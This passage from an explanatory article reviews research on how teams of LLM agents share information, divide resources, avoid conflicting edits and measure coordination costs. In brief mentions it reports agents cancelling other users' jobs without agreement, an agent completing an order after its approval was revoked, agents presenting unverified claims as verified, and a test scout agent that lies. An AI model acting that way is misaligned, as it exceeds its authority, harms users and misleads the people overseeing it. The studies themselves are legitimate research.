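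A poor result on such a test could just mean the decision was difficult. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) therefore recommends checking each task in two ways. An agent with all the facts should choose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, or the task is too hard. Before they talk, agents with only their own facts should choose correctly no more than 20 per cent of the time, or the facts aren't really spread out.

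In August 2026, Anthropic published a hidden-profile experiment in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option got a majority. Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models succeeded 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time.

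A result of 17 to 36 per cent is low. If each of the four agents voted by tossing a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31 per cent of the time. Most of the loss came from the discussion, since one agent could solve the same problems almost perfectly. Even the best groups were wrong in about 15 per cent of episodes, a high error rate when one agent could have read all the facts.

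For the group to succeed, the agent with the decisive fact has to recognise its importance and mention it, and the others have to give it enough weight against an apparent consensus. Anthropic compares the results with studies of people, in which group members never volunteer facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

Telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously is one remedy, but it could also make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Anthropic says that turning up a "simple dial" for trust would improve results on hidden profiles but worsen them with the liar.

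### Required and optional cooperation

In the hidden-profile experiment, the researchers divided the facts among the agents, so the agents had to share them. Many real teams could do their work without cooperating, though cooperating might make it more efficient. *Collab-Overcooked*, a benchmark in which language-model agents cook together in a simulated kitchen, now covers both required and optional cooperation.

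The original *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) makes cooperation necessary in two ways. The agents work in separate areas with different resources and can pass things only over a shared counter. Only one of them knows how to complete the task, so it has to explain the task to the other. Giving an agent more information would remove only the second need, because an agent that knew the recipe would still need help getting ingredients it couldn't reach.

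*Beyond Task Success*, an extended version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds kitchens in which either agent could finish the dish alone. The evaluation covers whether teams repeat actions unnecessarily, how promptly partners respond, whether messages are useful, and how much the results depend on an agent's partner. The experiments used models from three families and varied which model played which role.

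Teams with high success rates often coordinated wastefully. They took redundant actions, left requests unanswered or answered them late, and relied on a verifier to correct their moves. Results also depended strongly on which model had which role. Prompting agents to reason about their partner's beliefs and intentions improved some measures but didn't reliably remove these problems. A team that finishes the dish may therefore have gained nothing from its second member. When the dish doesn't require cooperation, the natural comparison is one agent working alone.

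### Silo-Bench

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well larger teams combine scattered data. The researchers split the input for each of 30 computing problems equally among the agents in a team of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each agent's share stayed the same size, so larger teams had more data to combine. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and decided what to send. The study used three models, for a total of 1,620 runs.

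The problems fall into three groups, according to the communication they need. In the first, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, as in finding the largest number. In the second, agents mainly need information from their neighbours, as in computing running totals along a list. In the third, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting all the numbers. A run counted as a full success only if every agent submitted the correct answer.

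DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, had an average success rate of 37 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 8 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. DeepSeek's rate was 62 per cent on the first group of problems, 35 per cent on the second and 12 per cent on the third. The amount of communication needed explains only part of this decline, because in both of the first two groups it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

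Liu and colleagues also gave the whole input to a single agent. These are the success rates, in per cent, for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Team size | Largest number and similar: one agent / team | Running totals and similar: one agent / team | Sorting and similar: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 / 82 | 90 / 62 | 80 / 41 |
| 10 | 77 / 51 | 73 / 22 | 60 / 9 |
| 50 | 33 / 18 | 30 / 6 | 27 / 0 |

The single agent also did worse as the data grew, but it beat the team in every comparison. The team figures are best treated as approximate, because they average 28 per cent over all sizes and problems, while the overall summary lists 17 per cent for the same model. If the lower figure is right, the single agent's advantage is larger.

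The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0 without being told to. But on sorting problems, having one agent collect everything made results worse because that agent had too much data to process.

Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which roughly half succeeded. The most common failure, in 112 runs, was that agents submitted answers before they had heard from enough of the others. For example, one agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others. In 90 runs the agents didn't agree on an answer, and in 86 they had all the data and still calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one problem. These counts only partly support the paper's claim that the main problem is that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it.

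Liu and colleagues also point out that partial scores were much higher than success rates. On the first group of problems, DeepSeek had a partial score of 88 per cent and a success rate of 62 per cent. But for these problems the partial score only measures how many agents got close to the right answer. An agent can get close with some of the data missing, so the gap is weak evidence that agents had all the data they needed.

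The three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and Mythos 5's result on hidden profiles suggests that newer models share information much better. An ordinary program would also solve all of these problems more reliably than a team of agents exchanging numbers. In the comparison, one agent could take in the whole input, so the benchmark doesn't test data too large for any single context, which is where a team is most clearly needed.

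### One context if the facts fit

As a practical rule, one agent should get all the facts if they fit in its context with plenty of room left. In Silo-Bench, even when a single agent struggled with the amount of data, dividing the data among a team made the results worse.

If the facts don't fit in one agent's context, someone has to decide what each agent must report. The agent that will make the decision should first tell the others what it needs to know, as Bob does when he sends the number of the item. When agents are choosing between options, each should list the facts it has, including those against its own preference, before any of them states a preference. That should make it harder for the group to settle on what everybody already knows, although neither Anthropic nor Liu and colleagues tested it. The collecting agent also needs a list of who has to report, so that it doesn't answer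 after hearing from 28 of 100. If the last step is a sum or a sort, a program should do it.

This only works if the designer can tell in advance which kinds of facts will matter. In a hidden profile, each agent's private fact looks minor until it is combined with the others. Asking agents to report everything avoids having to guess, but 50 reports of 20,000 tokens each total a million tokens, which brings back the original problem. For some questions, such as whether two long lists overlap, no short report can be enough.

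Sometimes the designer can't avoid splitting the facts among agents, for example when two companies won't show each other their records. But often the split comes from how the designer divided the work. In the factory example, one agent could instead take suppliers A to M in both factories' records, and the other could take N to Z. Each could then find any matches in its half without communicating with the other.

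## Redividing a task so that its parts do not conflict

In the factory example, giving each agent half of the alphabet removed the need to communicate without changing the question. People can often redivide a task that needs coordination in a similar way, so that the agents can't conflict or can conflict at only one point. Every method involves some loss, which is easiest to calculate for a shared limit.

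### Dividing a limit in advance

Suppose that in a later year the company's five divisions need 14, 12, 9, 8 and 5 million dollars. The total is 48 million, within the limit of 50 million, but agents working separately can't know that. The company could give each agent an envelope, a fixed amount that it may spend without asking anyone. If the envelopes add up to 50 million, nothing the agents choose can break the limit, so they don't need to coordinate. (In the terms of Bailis and colleagues, their spending becomes invariant confluent.)

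| Division | Request (millions) | Funded by equal envelopes of 10 | Funded after one reconciling step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 42 | 48 |

The envelopes leave 6 million in requests unmet while 8 million goes unspent. One agent that waits for all five requests and adds them up can fund them all.

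Let X be the total by which requests exceed their envelopes, and U the total left over in the other envelopes. The envelopes then fund

min(X, U)

less than a reconciling step would. Here X is 6 and U is 8, so the loss is 6 million. With the original requests of 14, 12, 11, 9 and 8 million, X is 7 and U is 3, so the loss is only 3 million. Envelopes lose nothing if every division needs at least its share, or if none needs more, so they work best when somebody can forecast the needs well.

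Giving each division a smaller budget and keeping a reserve leaves less unfunded. If each division gets 8 million and the company holds back 10 million, only A, B and C have to apply for more. They ask for 6, 4 and 1 million, which is 1 million more than the reserve, so the company funds 47 of the 48 million the divisions need. The company still has to reconcile requests, but only three instead of five.

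Some resources can't be split this way without risking a worse result. If three teams are hiring from the same ten candidates, the company could prevent clashes by giving each team its own three or four, but the best person for one team may be on another team's list.

### When nobody divides the limit

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, nobody had allocated the shared resource, and in one run the system accepted only about one request in 20,500. Rapid polling made some sense for each agent's own jobs, but it did not increase the system's capacity. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it warns that whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

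Good information alone doesn't prevent conflicts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so a good division would have finished all the jobs in two rounds. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had just received, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. All 12 groups did this, and after three rounds two jobs were still waiting. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts.

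In another version, nine agents learned that server A had recovered from a failure. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A, so A completed six jobs and B sat idle, although any agent that switched to B would have been sure to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with different numbers spread out and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number, because the different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a basis for choosing differently.

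Another solution is to have one agent allocate the resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios involved four shared resources: an overnight token budget for researchers, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's full calendar, and group orders or bookings. The results discussed here are for two Claude models, in teams whose agents could message one another.

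| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent for everyone / one per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for everyone / one per user |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget (% of best possible value) | 64 / 30 | 32 / 12 |
| Merge queue (% of best possible value) | 92 / 81 | 93 / 78 |
| Clinic (% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3 / 70.5 | 74.2 / 65.3 |

On the group orders and bookings, the single agent met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, the teams sharing the token budget reached 7 and 2 per cent of the best possible value.

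Teams sharing the token budget often started jobs that never finished, wasting tokens. Some agents never acted, and in teams of 16, only 10 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents did. Agents on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score doesn't mean that every user would be satisfied.

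Most of the gap came from missing priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the total value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent. In the merge queue, a team that knew the release manager's priorities, and whose lead immediately dropped the last change on the list, reached 97 per cent of the best value. Extra instructions also raised the clinic teams above 90 per cent. But the single agent's scores come from runs without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed single agent.

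### Fixing shared decisions first

The priority list, like the glossary for a manual, settles a decision the agents share so that they can then work separately. In software, an interface contract does this by describing what a piece of code accepts and returns. One line specifying that file permissions are text such as "755" would have prevented the earlier clash between the subagent that wrote the code and the one that wrote its tests.

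A contract takes time to write while the other agents wait, and a bad decision in it affects every part of the task. Changing it later can also mean a lot of rework. If the glossary replaces "client" with "customer" halfway through the work, every finished chapter that uses "client" becomes wrong. Adding a new term usually does no harm, so a team can often extend a contract safely even when changing it would mean too much rework.

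*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this approach on six small web programs. One agent wrote a skeleton with marked gaps, and up to five others filled the gaps at the same time. This was 21 per cent faster than filling them in sequence for a game of noughts and crosses, whose parts hardly depend on one another, but 39 per cent slower for an animated display of an algorithm, whose parts have to share their state. Waiting explains only part of the slowdown, because the parallel agents also wrote 82 to 189 per cent more code on the complex tasks.

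A contract protects only what it mentions. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released October 2026) describes a change to Django, a web framework. One agent removes an outdated argument from a component called Signal and deletes the field that stored it. The agents updating the rest of the code know that the argument is gone, but one of them works on code that still reads the deleted field when someone is debugging. The final tests therefore fail, even though every agent did its part correctly and in the planned order.

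### One writer per file, or a copy each

The simplest rule for shared files is that each file has one writer. Two agents that each choose one of five files at random will choose the same one 20 per cent of the time. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) therefore has agents claim a file before editing it, and the system rejects a second claim. Separate tasks sometimes require changes to the same file anyway. In the Django example, the plan assigns two agents different parts of the program, but both need to edit the same test file. One version silently replaces the other, and the tests still pass because some of them no longer check what they should.

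Giving each agent a separate copy of the code prevents such overwriting, as Cognition's isolated machines do, but leaves conflicts to be resolved at the end. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares separate copies with STORM, the paper's own system for agents that share one copy. STORM rejects an agent's edit if any file the agent has read has since changed, and shows the agent the new version. On 16 software projects, four Sonnet 4.6 agents with separate copies passed an average of 63.8 per cent of each project's tests, compared with 66.4 per cent for a single agent and 82.5 per cent for four agents using STORM.

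STORM's advantage over a single agent was less consistent with other models. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the single agent had the higher per-project average, but STORM passed more tests in total because it did better on large projects. Separate copies had a lower per-project average than the single agent with all three models.

A deeper weakness of single ownership is that it controls what agents write but not what they read. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a live computer cluster. Agent A is repairing services that run a faulty software version, while agent B is preparing a canary, a trial copy of one service that will later receive a little real traffic.

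1. A lists the services that need repair. The canary doesn't exist yet, so it isn't on the list.
2. B reads which version the original service is running, which is the faulty one.
3. B creates the canary with that version.
4. A repairs everything on its list.

The two agents never wrote to the same object and both report success, but the canary still has the fault. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished first, A would have found and repaired the canary. Giving each agent its own copy of the cluster wouldn't help, because nobody can copy a live cluster and merge it later.

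### Merging in any order

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, are data structures whose updates give the same result in whatever order they arrive. For example, to count spending, each agent keeps a tally that only it can increase. Two copies are merged by taking the higher tally for each agent, and the total is the sum of the tallies. Late or repeated messages don't change the final total. CRDTs for text give every inserted character a permanent identity and position, so all copies end up with the same document.

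But this guarantees only that the copies agree. If two agents sharing a budget of 100 each spend 60, their tallies will merge correctly to 120, which is 20 over budget. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, the merge will keep both versions and the program won't run.

Pugachev used a CRDT to combine the agents' code and had no merge failures in 600 runs. But an inspection of 60 runs found conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate definitions, in an estimated 5 to 10 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because Pugachev also gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't average 5 to 10 per cent.

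Cho and Lee combined a CRDT with file claims. Two Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger, and the same model scored the results from 0 to 1. The agents scored 0.58 with the CRDT alone and 0.67 when they also had claims and messages, while a single agent given the same amount of time scored 0.54. The benefit of the claims and messages is uncertain because the setup that lacked only those tools had just seven runs, too few to rule out that the tools made no difference.

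CRDTs suit work that agents only add to, such as a log or a list of sources. For shared text that agents revise, *S-Bus* (2026) recommends a check before each change takes effect.

### Drafts first, then one reconciling step

Agents can also work separately on provisional results, then settle all the conflicts in one step. This suits the budget because the requests are only five numbers, which are easy to change. It works poorly for the Flappy Bird example, since the reconciling agent would have to redraw the bird or the background. The method works best when the drafts are short or easy to compare and resolving a conflict wastes little of the work.

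A fixed rule for choosing between drafts isn't enough. When Cho and Lee's two agents worked in separate copies and the rule kept the newer version of each file, the result scored 0.46, worse than one agent alone. One agent's main file had overwritten the other's.

The reconciling agent can also become a bottleneck. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin of the programming-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that checked and combined the work of hundreds of others. It held them all up, so Cursor removed it. The agents now leave small errors for one another to fix, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. Tolerating errors in the meantime is reasonable for software nobody is using yet, but not for processing payments.

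### Redoing whatever conflicts

Databases often prevent conflicts with locks, which stop others from using an item until the lock's holder has finished. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when Cursor tried locks on a shared task list, twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three, and some failed to release their locks. Optimistic concurrency control instead lets every agent proceed, checks for conflicts before a change takes effect, and makes any agent whose change conflicts redo its work.

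Redoing work adds little time only if conflicts are rare. Suppose two agents each need time T and the chance that one has to start again is q. Working in parallel takes an expected time of (1 + q)T, compared with 2T for working in turn. This saves 45 per cent of the time if q is 0.1, but almost nothing if q is close to 1.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. With no coordination, only 13 per cent of runs were correct. Optimistic control restarted an agent 0.95 times per run on average. It was slower than having the agents work in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Locks reduced running time by only about 4 per cent.

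Their own method fixes an order at the start but lets both agents run. When one agent changes something the other has read, the system tells the reader, which then decides what it has to repair. The method was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and was wrong in about 5 per cent of runs because an agent misjudged whether a change mattered. These are the results for the canary:

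| Method | Time (seconds) | Canary has the right version |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 | No |
| Locks | 53.1 | Yes |
| Start again after a conflict | 63.7 | Yes |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 | Yes |

The ten pairs show how the methods handle frequent conflicts, but not how often real agents conflict. Repair also works only on actions that the system can undo. The system can restore a file but cannot recall an email or a payment, so it delays irreversible actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

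The check can be too strict. Suppose an agent sees a balance of 50 and decides to spend 10, but another agent's purchase then reduces the balance to 40. The first agent's purchase would fail a check for any change in the balance but pass a check that the balance covers it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) treats the choice between such conditions as the open question for agent systems. A check can also be too weak if the system doesn't know everything the agent read. Lyu and colleagues report that *S-Bus*, which reconstructs what agents have read from their network traffic, missed 74 per cent of reads in a programming test.

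### Acting on outdated information

Agents may not act on a shared record even when it is correct. In an example from *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a procurement agent receives notice that an approval has been revoked but completes the order anyway. A record of the approval, the revocation and the order doesn't show whether the agent had seen the notice before it ordered, or whether a later cancellation went through.

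Yu and colleagues compared 398 pairs of runs in which only one run met its obligations. After they removed details such as who had received a message, the two records were identical in 328 pairs. So a log for a team of agents should include what each agent received and used, as well as the contents of the shared record.

People also examined 360 ordinary runs and found that 43 violated an obligation. In 29 of these, an agent made an unsupported assumption, such as promising delivery after failing to check the stock. In eight, an agent presented something unverified as verified. The 43 runs had 47 problems in total, and only ten were of any other kind, including any use of outdated information. Outdated information was therefore a smaller problem than unsupported assumptions in this sample, though a third of the runs came from a collection that contained only failed tasks.

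A check just before an action can catch outdated information. When Yu and colleagues' system finds such information, it blocks the action until the agent has read the current state. In a simulated set of phone apps with deliberately introduced faults, agents succeeded in 122 of 180 runs with this system, compared with 89 under simpler rules that had the same power to block actions. In a separate test on long tasks, the system increased token use by 24.6 per cent and added five seconds per task.

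Paliskara and colleagues found a similar problem in group orders. In at least 94 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order, the special request had reached the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. They then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without it.

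### Ordering only the work that conflicts

A team can also keep a task's original division and put only the conflicting parts in order. Mraz and colleagues tested this on four programming tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 taking turns as planner and worker. They averaged the results over five runs and compared four ways of carrying out a plan:

- Sequential: one subtask at a time.
- Uncoordinated: as many subtasks as possible at once.
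- Task-ordered: each subtask waits for those that the plan puts before it.
- Conflict-ordered: in addition, any two subtasks run in order if one changes something that the other reads or changes.

| Task | Success | Time, tokens and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bug with a diagnosis and a list of files to fix | Agents repaired earlier faults even when uncoordinated | Uncoordinated: up to 2.4 times faster and about 26 per cent cheaper |
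| 2. Mathematical error, described only by its symptoms | Defective plans under all four methods | Parallel work was faster, but from a defective plan |
| 3. Fault in combining media files, with a diagnosis | Defective plans under all four methods | Parallel work was faster, but from a defective plan |
| 4. The Django change, with a plan written by a person | Sequential and conflict-ordered: correct. Task-ordered: wrong | Task-ordered: about 40 per cent less time, no saving in tokens. Conflict-ordered: 1.23 times as fast as sequential, with similar token use |

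Task 1 went well without coordination because its instructions already described the important dependencies. In tasks 2 and 3 the planner didn't understand the problem well enough, and no ordering of the subtasks could correct that.

Task 4 is the best evidence for ordering only the parts that conflict, but the researchers found the conflicts by running the task-ordered plan, letting it fail, and giving the failed plan back to the planner. The failed run took about 0.6 times as long as running everything in sequence and the repaired run about 0.8, so the two together took about 1.4 times as long. For a single job, ordering only the conflicting parts saves time only if someone can identify the conflicts without a failed run.

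## Measuring what coordination costs and whether it pays

Each way of preventing conflicts has a different drawback. Locks make agents wait, restarts use up tokens, and fixed budget envelopes leave money unspent. Weighing these drawbacks against one another, or against the benefit of using a team, requires deciding what to measure and what to compare the team with.

### Three baselines

Suppose a coordinated team solves 70 of 100 tasks, a single agent solves 60, the same team without coordination solves 50, and a single agent allowed to spend as much as the team solves 69. The team's advantage depends on the baseline. A company that now uses one agent would gain 10 tasks by switching to the team, but it could gain 9 of those by spending more on the single agent. If the company has already decided to divide the work, coordination adds 20 tasks.

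Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published comparisons. In one, by Choi and colleagues, accuracy was 67.0 per cent for a single model, 71.5 per cent for five agents that debated, and 74.7 per cent when the same five agents voted without debating. Debate beat the single model by 4.5 points, but it lowered the five agents' accuracy by about 3 points compared with voting alone.

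Five of the nine studies compared teams with both a single answer from one model and several independent answers combined. The team beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the combined answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts don't show how often teams help in general.

The baseline agent's budget can sometimes differ from the team's. If an agent that spends 1 dollar does as well as a team that spends 3, the team has gained nothing, and giving the agent more money could only strengthen that conclusion. If the team does better, the comparison shows little about whether coordination helped, because the agent might also have improved with 3 dollars. A gain can be credited to the team only if the baseline spends at least as much.

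*PACE* lists six resources that a baseline could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or checkers. No baseline can match all six at once, so researchers should choose which to match before seeing the results.

It is also easy to underestimate a team's budget. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

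KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

single answers, where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, this is 15 + 8 = 23 answers. A debate of this shape in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment used as many tokens as about 22. A vote among five answers would therefore get less than a quarter of the debate's budget.

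### Measures of cost and error

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) defines several of the common measures. Suppose a single agent solves 60 per cent of tasks, using 10 turns (calls to the model) and 50,000 tokens per task. A team solves 70 per cent, using 30 turns, 12 messages between agents and 150,000 tokens per task.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
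|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | Team's tokens / baseline's tokens | 3 |
| Token overhead | (Team's tokens − baseline's tokens) / baseline's tokens | 200% |
| Success per million tokens | Success rate / millions of tokens per task | 12 for the agent, 4.7 for the team |
| Coordination efficiency | Success rate / (team's turns / single agent's turns) | 0.60 for the agent, 0.23 for the team |
| Message density | Messages between agents / turns | 0.4 |
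| Task-level error amplification | Team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate | 0.75 |

A team that uses three times as many tokens as a single agent has an overhead of 200 per cent, not 300, though people often confuse the two. Overhead can also measure something other than tokens. Kim and colleagues report overheads of 58 to 515 per cent for different arrangements and describe them as token budgets, but the percentages match the numbers of turns, and the study held reasoning tokens equal. An overhead of 515 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the bill was six times as high. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents, which would mean one solved task for every 15 tokens, so the figure makes more sense per million.

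Success per token is an average, and averages nearly always favour the single agent. In the example, the single agent uses about 83,000 tokens per solved task. For every 100 tasks, the team solves 10 more and uses 10 million more tokens, or a million for each additional success. Whether that is too much depends on what a solved task is worth, which none of the measures in the table includes.

Message density measures how much agents communicate, but it counts a message of 20 tokens the same as one of 2,000. Redundancy is meant to measure how much of their work overlaps. Kim and colleagues define it as the average similarity of the agents' outputs, with each output converted to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The two measures could differ a lot, since two agents can repeat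 the same search and write different reports. Redundancy can also be useful, as when several agents attempt one problem so that they can compare answers.

Error amplification also has two meanings. The task-level ratio in the table compares final results, and a value below 1 means the team fails less often than a single agent. The trace-level ratio uses the records of a run to estimate how much failures between agents add to the work. Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent agents. This can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because their single agents failed 53 per cent of the time and no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. The study's task-level ratios were about 1.1 to 1.3.

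Elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. Suppose an orchestrator plans for 2 minutes, five subagents work in parallel for 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 minutes, and the orchestrator then takes 3 minutes to combine the results. The agents work for 37 minutes in total, but the user waits 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 minutes. Shortening any subagent's job except the longest wouldn't reduce that wait.

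Token use and elapsed time are both worth reporting because a system can use fewer tokens yet take longer. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs, but the multi-agent runs took the longest. The two groups did different tasks, so this doesn't show that using multiple agents saves tokens.

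### Why agents pay to read the same text again

A token ratio is only a rough guide to the bill. With every call, an agent sends the model its whole record so far. Providers cache the part that the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. *Context Has a Price* (2026) writes the cost as

U + cC + pO,

where U is fresh input, C is cached input and O is output, all in tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) lists prices for Claude Sonnet of 3 dollars per million fresh tokens, 0.30 for cached tokens and 15 for output, so c is 0.1 and p is 5. (Anthropic also charges separately for storing text in the cache, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).)

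A job that uses 20,000 fresh tokens, 200,000 cached tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs as much as 20,000 + 20,000 + 50,000 = 90,000 fresh tokens, or 27 cents. The cached tokens are 87 per cent of the total but 22 per cent of the cost.

In longer jobs its share of the cost rises, because the agent rereads a longer record each time. If each turn adds t tokens, then over n turns the model reads

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

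tokens, as *Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows. With 500 new tokens per turn and 100 turns, the agent adds 50,000 tokens of text and the model reads about 2.5 million.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a billion tokens from ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Cache reads made up 94.8 per cent of the tokens and output 0.4 per cent. At Sonnet prices, with cache writes priced as fresh input, cache reads would be about 59 per cent of the cost and output 11 per cent.

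Dividing a job between agents could reduce the number of tokens read. Two agents that each take 50 turns read about 1.3 million tokens in total, half as many as one agent taking 100 turns, because neither rereads the other's record. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task with a fresh context would have cut the energy used for the engineer's work by about 60 per cent.

The saving disappears if the team takes many more turns in total. Each subagent has to read the instructions and relevant files before it starts, then reread them on every turn. Orchestrators and checkers add more turns. A subagent on a different model also starts with an empty cache, as *TurnCost* (2026) points out. Suppose a strong model can reread 100,000 cached tokens for 3 cents at Sonnet's price. A cheaper model that charges $1 per million fresh tokens costs 10 cents to read them once, so using it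 saves money only if it then does enough of the work.

Cost comparisons can mislead if they undercount subagents' tokens or rely on a single run. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the last call each subagent made, which understated the subagents' tokens by a factor of ten. Adding up only that log therefore makes teams look much cheaper than they are. In the gateway experiments, one task with one setup took anywhere from 7 to 18 turns, so a comparison based on one run of one task may mostly reflect chance.

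### The Coordination Tax

Ju's token ratio compares a coordinated team with the same agents working without an orchestrator. In the ten simulated tasks, the coordinated teams used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. No run gave the whole task to a single agent, so the ratios don't show how a team's token use compares with a single agent's.

Ju uses them to estimate how much an organisation wastes if it coordinates everything. Suppose it has n tasks, each costing 1 unit without coordination and c units with it, and a share f of them need coordination to come out right. Coordinating everything costs nc. Coordinating only the tasks that need it costs n(1 − f) + nfc. The difference is

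nc − n(1 − f) − nfc = n(1 − f)(c − 1),

and dividing by the total spending, nc, gives what Ju calls the Coordination Tax:

T = (1 − f)(c − 1) / c.

In Ju's list of business workflows, f is 17/65, or about 0.26. With c = 2.3, the tax is 0.74 × 1.3/2.3, or 42 per cent. With c = 4.4, it is 0.74 × 3.4/4.4, or 57 per cent. For the occupational tasks, where f is about 0.58, Ju gets a tax of 24 to 32 per cent.

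Ju's abstract describes these percentages as shares of coordination spending, but the formula divides by all spending, including the work itself. If we count only the spending that coordination adds to the work, n(c − 1), the avoidable share is 1 − f, which doesn't depend on c. For the workflows, it is 74 per cent.

Ju calls the tax an upper bound, mainly because the formula assumes that an organisation coordinates every task, whether or not the task needs it, and few do. If c is 3 and a company coordinates the 17 workflows that need it plus half of the 48 that don't, it wastes about 33 per cent of its spending, compared with 49 per cent if it coordinates all 65.

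The formula also applies one value of c to every task, and the value of 4.4 comes from scheduling production on shared lines, a task that did need coordination. The money a company could save depends on the ratio for tasks that don't need it. That ratio averaged about 2.9 over the three models, while the tasks that needed coordination averaged 3.5. With separate ratios, c₁ for tasks that don't need coordination and c₂ for tasks that do, the avoidable share becomes

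(1 − f)(c₁ − 1) / [(1 − f)c₁ + fc₂],

which is 46 per cent here, near the lower end of Ju's range.

The formula still assumes that all tasks are equally large and that correctness is the only benefit of coordination. It counts an orchestrator that makes five regional reports easier to read as an avoidable expense, though the company may be glad to pay for it. Ratios from Ju's short simulations are also weak evidence about a team that writes software for an hour.

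### Fifty web applications

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) measured costs on longer tasks. The company, which tests AI models, had agents build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Each application needs a database, a user interface and a connection between them, so the work divides naturally, but mismatches between the parts can break the application. In the benchmark, *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), agents click through each finished application to test whether it works, and the score is the average share of tests passed. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of 16 models scored 61.8 per cent.

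In October 2026, Vals AI tested OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as single agents and as teams, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The single agents and the teams got the same task, tools and grading. Each team had a lead agent that could run up to five subagents at once and was told to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and check the results. Each of the eight setups built every application once.

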